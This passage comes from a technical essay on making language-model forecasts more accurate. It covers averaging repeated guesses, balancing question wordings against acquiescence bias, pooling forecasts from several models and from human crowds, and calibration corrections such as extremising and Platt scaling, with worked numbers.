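People can also improve an estimate by averaging their own guesses, an effect that psychologists call the crowd within. Vul and Pashler (2008) found that the average of two guesses from one person was more accurate than a single guess, and that waiting before the second guess increased the benefit. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) replicated the basic effect in *Measuring the crowd within again*, both for immediate second guesses and for guesses made three weeks later. A delay may help because people forget some of the reasoning behind their first answer. A model in a new session has no access to its earlier answer, but the question and its training are still the same.

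Herzog and Hertwig tested what they call dialectical bootstrapping, a way to get a more independent second guess. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half the students later guessed again. The others assumed their first guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and then made a second guess. The table shows the benefit of averaging each kind of second guess with the first.

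| Second guess | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, no special instruction | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column explains much of the difference. When two guesses are averaged, their errors partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low, but not if both are too high. In the hospital example, the "succeed" and "not fail" wordings give 67% and 61%, which are 12 and 6 points too high, so their average is 9 points too high. "Succeed" and "not succeed" give 67% and 51%. The second is 4 points too low, so their average is only 4 points too high.

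With forecasts, the true value in this comparison is the probability of the event, which nobody observes. The outcome is either 0% or 100%, so two forecasts cannot be on opposite sides of it.

The evidence for the special instruction is weaker than the table suggests. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no advantage over guessing again. Students who received no special instruction repeated their first guess in 20% of cases, compared with 1% for the others. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement, which these unchanged answers pull toward zero. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), they accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that the method is meant to produce more varied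 second guesses and that these shouldn't be removed from the comparison.

A guess from a second person usually improves an average more than further guesses from the first person. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that the average of many guesses from one person was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses from different people. The variance formula would give this result if one person's errors had a correlation above 0.5 with each other and different people's errors were independent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) similarly argues that a second run of one language model adds less information than a run of a different model with similar skill.

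### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in one reply would take less compute than making several calls, but the model can base each new estimate on the ones it has already written. In an example from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Their weighted average was 1.925%, so they gave a range around the direct answer but barely corrected it.

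Jhang then tested four models on problems with known solutions, comparing four ways of answering. The framing problems had two versions, one with success rates and one with the matching failure rates, and the model had to estimate the same probability in both. Other problems required the model to update a probability after new evidence. All figures are in percentage points.

| Format | Error on framing problems | Gap between the two frames | Error on updating problems |
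|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.89 | 9.22 | 5.05 |
| Show the arithmetic, then answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 0.08 | 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 2.13 | 4.04 | 10.51 |

Asking for weights made several estimates less accurate, raising the framing error by 2.05 points and the gap between frames by 3.88. These increases must have come from changes in the estimates the models wrote, not from how they were averaged, because the results changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang ignored the weights in the same replies and counted the estimates equally.

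Using several weighted estimates instead of a direct answer reduced the framing error by 5.76 points, averaged across the four models. This reduction came entirely from Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points, while the average error of the other three models rose by 2.8 points. The gap between frames fell by 5.18 points, which did not meet the study's test for an improvement.

Both formats with several estimates did worse than a direct answer on the updating problems, so a smaller framing effect didn't mean better probabilities in general. Showing the arithmetic worked best on both kinds of problem, but no formula gives the correct answer for an election forecast. For forecasting, separate calls are the safer way to test different wordings.

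### Choosing the wordings

A set of wordings can introduce a bias if most of them state the same event. Averaging leaves this share of the acquiescence:

remaining acquiescence = *a* × (share of wordings stating the event − share stating its complement)

If eight of ten wordings state success and two state failure, a 5-point acquiescence bias still shifts the average by 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. Asking a model for ten paraphrases of "Will the appeal succeed?" can easily produce this imbalance, because most of them will also state success. The safest approach is to write the wordings in complete sets of four, weight them equally, and finalize them before anyone sees the forecasts, so that nobody can drop an answer because it looks wrong.

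*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not mere spread among estimates. A confusing question can create spread by making the model misunderstand the event. Before using a new wording, a forecaster should check that it has the same resolution rules as the original and, if possible, score the answers it produces on resolved questions.

Opinion fuzzing is a proposal to vary the model, the wording and the simulated perspective, then average the answers and study how they differ. The name refers to software fuzzing, in which testers run a program on many varied inputs to find faults. Opinion fuzzing could show, for example, that a forecast changes by 10 points when the question mentions failure but hardly changes when the model simulates a different expert. The simulated perspectives also need balancing, since an "optimistic investor" adds a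 bias unless the set includes a comparable pessimist.

The range of answers across framings is not a reliable measure of uncertainty about the event. A model may answer 50% under every wording of a question about a fair coin toss, although the result is completely uncertain. It may also answer 80% under every wording of another question because it missed the same news each time.

At the prices used in the proposal, four short calls to Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 4 cents, assuming 650 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 250 of output per call. Searching for news and reasoning at length can cost much more.

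A forecaster can save money by searching once and giving the same documents to all four calls. Any differences between the answers then come from the wording or sampling noise. If the search misses an article, though, all four forecasts will lack it. Separate searches would reduce that risk, but the wording might also influence what the model searches for.

Ordinary software should calculate the average, rather than a language model. Alur and colleagues tested a model that read all ten forecasts and wrote a combined one. Its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the simple mean's 0.1140. A model that had to choose the best of the ten scored 0.1191. They found that models gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. A version that could run new searches to settle disagreements scored 0.1125, better than the mean, but it replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in the change.

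The main risk of a balanced set is that the model may interpret some wordings less accurately than others, as gpt-4o-mini seemed to do with negated questions. Three of the four wordings in the hospital example contain "not" or are about failure, so lower accuracy on these could outweigh the benefit of cancelling the bias.

A fair test would compare one call for each of the four wordings with four calls using the original wording. If the biases are as large as in the hospital example and the wordings are equally easy to understand, the expected gain is 0.0128, which would take about 300 independent questions to detect. If the biases are half as large, the gain falls to 0.0032 and detecting it would take about 1,200.

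## Combining forecasts from different models

A balanced set of wordings can cancel errors caused by how a question is worded, but the answers all come from one model and share its gaps in knowledge. Different models may make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts may partly cancel those mistakes.

### The twelve-model crowd of 2024

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to forecast each question three times within two days of its opening. The crowd's forecast was the median of all answers.

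The model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The median forecast of the people in the tournament scored 0.19. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the two crowds as equally accurate, but their test could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, which is more than the model crowd's 0.05 advantage over always answering 50%.

The crowd beat its average member, which scored about 0.23, but GPT-4 alone did better, scoring 0.15. GPT-4's lead may have been partly luck, because the only significant differences between models involved the weakest one, Cohere's Coral. Someone choosing a model in 2023 also had little reason to rely on GPT-4, which hadn't beaten a constant forecast of 50% in an earlier tournament.

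The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that acquiescence may explain the difference. The evidence is weak, because the shortfall is about 1.4 standard deviations, and chance would often produce one that large even if the forecasts were right on average. Also asking how likely each event was not to happen would have been a better test. If the crowd's medians really were 12 points too high throughout, this would have added about 0.015 to its Brier score, and taking the median of twelve models did not prevent it.

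### Four pooling rules and a shared error

A pooling rule combines several forecasts of one event into a single probability. Common rules include the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and log-odds pooling. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Log-odds pooling averages the forecasts' log-odds, a method that can also combine the answers to opposite wordings of a question.

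Suppose five models would forecast 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 85% without any shared error, but the wording of the question raises every forecast by 10 points, to 50%, 60%, 65%, 75% and 95%.

| Pooling rule | Without the shared error | With the shared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.0% | 69.0% | 10.0 points |
| Trimmed mean | 56.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 points |
| Median | 55.0% | 65.0% | 10.0 points |
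| Log-odds | 60.6% | 73.4% | 12.8 points |

All four rules keep the shared error. Log-odds pooling enlarges it here, because moving from 85% to 95% is a large change in odds.

The rules differ in how much a forecast far from the others affects the result. If the 95% forecast became 99%, the mean would rise by 0.8 points and the log-odds pool by 5.9 points, to 79.3%. The median and trimmed mean wouldn't change. Log-odds pooling therefore suits models whose confident forecasts have usually been justified. If one of the models may be unreliable, the median is a better choice.

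Choosing the median or the mean hardly mattered for repeated runs of the AIA Forecaster, but it did for members of the public answering the same ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues report that the median forecast in a survey of the general public scored 0.145, while the mean scored 0.159 (lower is better). For superforecasters, who make fewer wild guesses, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112.

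Some rules also produce incoherent forecasts from coherent ones. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, turns the five higher forecasts into 66%. Applied to the same models' forecasts for the complement (50%, 40%, 35%, 25% and 5%), it gives 16%. The two pooled forecasts add up to only 82%, although each model's own two forecasts add up to 100%. The four rules in the table don't have this problem.

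### How much different models disagree

The averaging identity introduced earlier implies that the mean forecast can improve on its average member only as much as the members disagree. Models from different companies may disagree very little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. It used seven models, each from a different company, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

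Each forecast gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The Brier score added the squared errors for the three outcomes, so it ranged from 0 to 2, and equal probabilities would score 0.667. The seven models scored between 0.506 and 0.546. Averaging their forecasts improved on their mean score by only 0.0047, about 1% of a typical score, and the averaged forecast's score did not differ significantly from any single model's.

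In the football study, averaging the models' forecasts improved the score by 0.0047. Spread over three outcomes, that gain implies that a model's probability typically differed from the group's average by about 4 percentage points. Repeated runs of the AIA Forecaster varied by about 7 points. Although the questions were different, this suggests that independent searches can produce as much variety as different models do. Giving the football models web access improved the score by 0.023, nearly five times the gain from averaging them.

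Schröder and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.943 between the models' probabilities, but a different quantity, the correlation between their errors, limits how much averaging helps. Two models that both identify the favorites will give highly correlated forecasts even if their remaining mistakes are unrelated. If the error correlation were 0.9, averaging seven models would help about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones, compared with 1.75 if it were 0.5.

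### The value of a less similar member

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* tests which models are worth combining, using 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. The candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on other forecasting questions. The researchers retrieved information in advance, so no model could gain an advantage by searching better.

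GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave very similar probabilities, while Grok and the fine-tuned model were less similar to the others. The study scored every possible team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The table shows how many points lower the best score available without each model was, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

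| Model removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 1.7 points |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | About 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | Less than 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 0.1 points |

Grok was third best on its own but the hardest model to replace in the combined forecast. GPT-5 and Gemini were almost interchangeable, and combining just those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one. Adding the fine-tuned model to the mix gained about 2.7 points.

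The mixtures of three models are better evidence for combining models than the teams of five forecasts. The search could have put all the weight on one model, but the best mixture gave 56% to the fine-tuned model, 26% to Gemini and 18% to GPT-5. The paper stresses that the best team never took all five forecasts from one model, but this was impossible because each team could take at most three from any model.

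These results are uncertain. The study chose the best teams using the same 113 questions it used to score them, which favors lucky combinations, and it reports no confidence intervals. The paper treats the order of the models' contributions as reliable and their size as approximate, but with so few questions, even the order could change.

### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker forecasters can match a stronger one. They used 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, each a combination of a model, a prompt and the information it received. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, and the members of each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they compared the best forecaster with pairs of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all.

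Besides fixed rules such as the mean, they tested rules with weights learned from half of the questions and scored on the other half. Learned linear pooling adds the forecasts after multiplying each by its weight:

pooled forecast = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂, up to a maximum of 1

Learned log-odds pooling applies the weights to the log-odds instead.

| Pooling rule | Pairs at least as good as the best forecaster | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | Pairs at least as good as both members |
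|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 4.1% | 31.1% | 58.7% |

The paper's main result is that learned linear pooling produced at least one winning pair in 11 of the 16 groups. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, and Peng and colleagues identified the winners from their test scores, so someone choosing a pair in advance would succeed less often. The share of all pairs that won, 28.1%, is a better guide to that person's chances. Peng and colleagues also used the test scores to choose the best forecaster, which made the target harder to beat and so made wins less likely.

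The mean did at least as well as both models in about two-thirds of the pairs. It needs no past data, so it is useful to someone who has two decent models and doesn't know which is better. Adding more models helped little. With learned linear pooling, 12 groups had a winning combination for three models, and 11 did for four or five.

Part of linear pooling's large advantage over log-odds pooling could come from the base rate, as in the earlier PaLM 2 example. Linear weights don't have to add up to 1, so fitting them can lower every forecast if most events in the training half didn't happen. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 would turn two forecasts of 50% into 45%. Learned log-odds pooling always leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50%. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single forecasters couldn't generally explain the gains of the pairs, but this doesn't settle why linear pooling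 did so much better.

The data split may have made this easier. ForecastBench includes combined questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in one. The main analysis divided the parts of these questions at random between the training and test halves, so related parts of one question could appear in both.

### Adding a human crowd

People and markets may make errors that language models don't. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast from a forecasting tournament and let each model revise its own forecast. They compared the revised forecast with a plain average of the model's original forecast and the human median.

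| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's revision after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average of the model's first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The average was significantly better than the revision for both models. Simple arithmetic was also better than a language model at combining ten runs of the AIA Forecaster.

Alur and colleagues combined forecasts from their system, the AIA Forecaster, with prediction market prices on 1,610 questions. The system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system contributed something the market price lacked, even though it was less accurate on its own. The weights, fitted to outcomes, were about one-third for the system and two-thirds for the market.

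Combining forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy. On a set of 76 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and a weighted average of the two scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. With only 76 questions, errors in estimating the weights could easily have raised the score by more than the market's extra information lowered it.

### Evidence from Metaculus tournaments

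Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers' bots forecast unresolved questions, so later events can't leak into the forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots that competed from January to April 2026. It ranked the bots on one set of questions and grouped the best ones into teams, combining their forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median. It then compared the teams with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions.

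The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, meaning that it gave the actual outcome a probability about 4% lower than theirs, on geometric average. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Performance fell as teams grew larger, then leveled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best.

The benefit may have leveled off so early because the leading bots used similar models. All ten of the highest-ranked survey respondents outside Metaculus used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The bots in such a team use different searches and prompts but may share the errors of one model family.

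The best team of bots hasn't always been large. Metaculus's selection method chose nine bots in the third quarter of 2024 but only one in the fourth. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's best in-house bot finished second out of 96 using only OpenAI's o3 and a news search service, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*. Metaculus's bots usually combine five runs of the same model, so averaging helped here too, but the bot didn't need a mix of models to do well.

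By spring 2026, the best in-house bot had fallen to 18th place. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined multiple forecasts. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, finished 11th. It took the median of forecasts from several models, including Grok, which was chosen because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest. Metaculus warns against treating the winner's design as the cause of its success, and the same caution applies to nostreambot.

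In Metaculus's survey of the fall 2025 tournament, 86% of prizewinners combined several forecasts. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of losing bots that did the same. Metaculus recommends combining three to seven runs from different model families, which is consistent with the small teams' results and the gains from combining less similar models.

### Whether mixing companies offsets bias

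The results in *OptimismBench* suggest that averaging forecasts from models with opposite biases is a simple way to cancel bias. GPT-5.4 had a complement gap of +10.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of −7.7, so averaging their forecasts for each question would give a gap of (10.0 − 7.7) / 2 = +1.15 points.

In the additive model, ignoring tone, these gaps mean acquiescence of +5.0 points for GPT-5.4 and −3.85 for Sonnet. Suppose both models also have a desirability bias of 6 points. In the exam example, where the unbiased chance of passing is 60%, they would answer:

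| Forecaster | Pass | Not pass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 39% | 110% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.15% | 30.15% | 92.3% |
| Average of the two models | 66.575% | 34.575% | 101.15% |

The averaged forecasts are almost coherent, but the forecast for passing is still 6.6 points too high, including all 6 points of desirability bias. Someone who asked only about passing would have done better with Sonnet alone, because its negative acquiescence happened to offset most of its desirability bias.

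It is unknown whether the two real models share a desirability bias, because the complement gap can't show it. Mixing their forecasts would reduce one model's bias toward good outcomes only if the other model had less of that bias or was biased toward bad outcomes.

Even for acquiescence, cancellation depends on which models are paired. Of the 16 models that Cho and Koshiyama tested, 14 had positive gaps, so only 28 of the 120 possible pairs combine a positive gap with a negative one. The average gap across all 16 models is +7.5 points. The gaps also varied between scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet. If the two models' gaps vary independently, their average would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points around +1.15.

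Asking each model about both the event and its complement is more dependable. This removes any constant bias toward "yes" from each model's forecast before pooling, and a developer can then choose models for their accuracy and for how much their errors differ.

### Extremising a cautious forecast

Pooling can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose two models start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both then forecast 75%. If the pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds by nine and justify a forecast of 90%, but the average is still 75%. If both models found the same evidence, 75% is correct.

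Single models can also be too cautious. In an example from Alur and colleagues, o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 estimated that it had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week. But o3 still lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknown risks.

Extremising moves a pooled forecast away from 50%. In its log-odds form, it multiplies the average log-odds by a number *d* greater than 1:

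log(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)) = *d* × average of log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ))

Platt scaling applies a similar correction to one forecast, which may itself be an average:

log(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*

The number *a* makes forecasts more extreme if it is above 1 and more cautious if it is between 0 and 1. The number *c* shifts all forecasts up or down. Without that shift, the formula becomes:

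*p̂* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Alur and colleagues show that extremising is the same as log-odds pooling followed by Platt scaling with *a* = *d* and *c* = 0.

The five forecasts of 50%, 60%, 65%, 75% and 95% have an average log-odds of 1.014. Multiplying this by √3 (about 1.73) gives 1.755, or a probability of 85.3%. Platt scaling their mean of 69% with the same multiplier gives 80.0%. Moving from 69% to 80% improves the expected Brier score by 0.012 if 80% of such events happen, and worsens it by the same amount if 69% happen.

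### Calibration results from the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested the four corrections below on 498 ForecastBench questions. Two use a fixed multiplier of √3, which came from earlier theoretical work, not their own data. The other two use Platt scaling fitted to outcomes, either from other questions in the same set or from an older set by Halawi and colleagues.

| Correction | Brier score |
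|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling with a multiplier of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Log-odds extremising with a multiplier of √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the same question set | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the older question set | 0.1104 |

Platt scaling with the fixed multiplier improved the score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten runs. Nearly all of the benefit was available without fitting any parameters. Parameters fitted on the older questions improved the score only about half as much, probably because the older forecasts needed a different correction.

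The correction helped most for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. It has little effect near 50%, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve.

Leaked outcomes can make extremising look better than it is. If a model has partly memorised the outcome, its forecast will lean toward it, and extremising that forecast will usually improve its score. The AIA Forecaster's test used questions that had already resolved. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, but replacing the forecasts for heavily affected questions with 50% changed the uncorrected Brier score by less than 1%.

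Tournament data also support the correction. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also describes a backtest by Phan and colleagues in which Platt scaling improved their system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, although the system's results didn't hold up on another question set.

Bot developers nevertheless disagree about extremising. One reason may be that Metaculus's logarithmic scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes, and a multiplier of √3 turns 95% into 99.4%. In the fall 2025 survey, 38% of prizewinners capped their forecasts away from 0% and 100%, and they tended to score higher than the other winners. A developer can do both by extremising moderate forecasts and capping the results.

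A fixed multiplier above 1 is the wrong correction for an overconfident model, such as the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Platt scaling fitted to outcomes can reduce the overconfidence, but it requires resolved questions similar to the new ones.

### Why calibration can't find the desirable outcome

Extremising also magnifies shared errors. In the five-model example, the mean was 69% with a 10-point shared error and 59% without it. With a multiplier of √3, these means become 80.0% and 65.3%, so the error grows to 14.7 points.

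Extremising can also enlarge the complement gap. Forecasts of 70% for an event and 40% for its complement become 81.3% and 33.1%, which raises the gap from 10 to 14.4 points. Someone using both methods should therefore average the opposite wordings first and then extremise the result. The two forecasts here imply 70% and 60% for the event, and their average of 65% becomes 74.5%, which leaves 25.5% for the complement.

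Neither extremising nor ordinary Platt scaling can correct a desirability bias, because the probability is their only input. Suppose a model gives a 66% chance to a student passing an exam and a 66% chance to a river flooding a town. If the bias raises forecasts of good outcomes and lowers forecasts of bad ones by 6 points, the unbiased forecasts are 60% for the exam and 72% for the flood. Either method must adjust both forecasts to the same number. Multiplying the log odds by √3, for example, gives 76%, which is 16 points too high for the exam and 4 points too high for the flood.

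The formula needs to know which outcome is good. One way is to add a valence variable *v*, which is +1 if the stated event is good, −1 if it is bad and 0 if it is neither:

log(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c* + *g* × *v*

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0 and *g* = −0.27, the two forecasts of 66% become 59.7% for the exam and 71.8% for the flood.

The term *g* corrects for desirability bias, and *c* corrects for acquiescence bias. When a question states the complement instead, *v* changes sign but *c* doesn't. The valence term therefore lowers the chance of passing and raises the chance of failing, and it keeps a coherent pair of forecasts coherent. The constant *c* moves both forecasts in the same direction. If most of the questions used to fit the formula resolved No, *c* will also partly reflect that imbalance, so the data should include each question in both its original and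 reversed wording.

Someone has to label each possible outcome as good or bad before the result is known, and many political outcomes are good for some people and bad for others. Fitting *g* also takes a lot of data. Reliably detecting a 6-point desirability bias in a model with a Brier score of about 0.20 would take about 440 independent questions, half about good events and half about bad ones.
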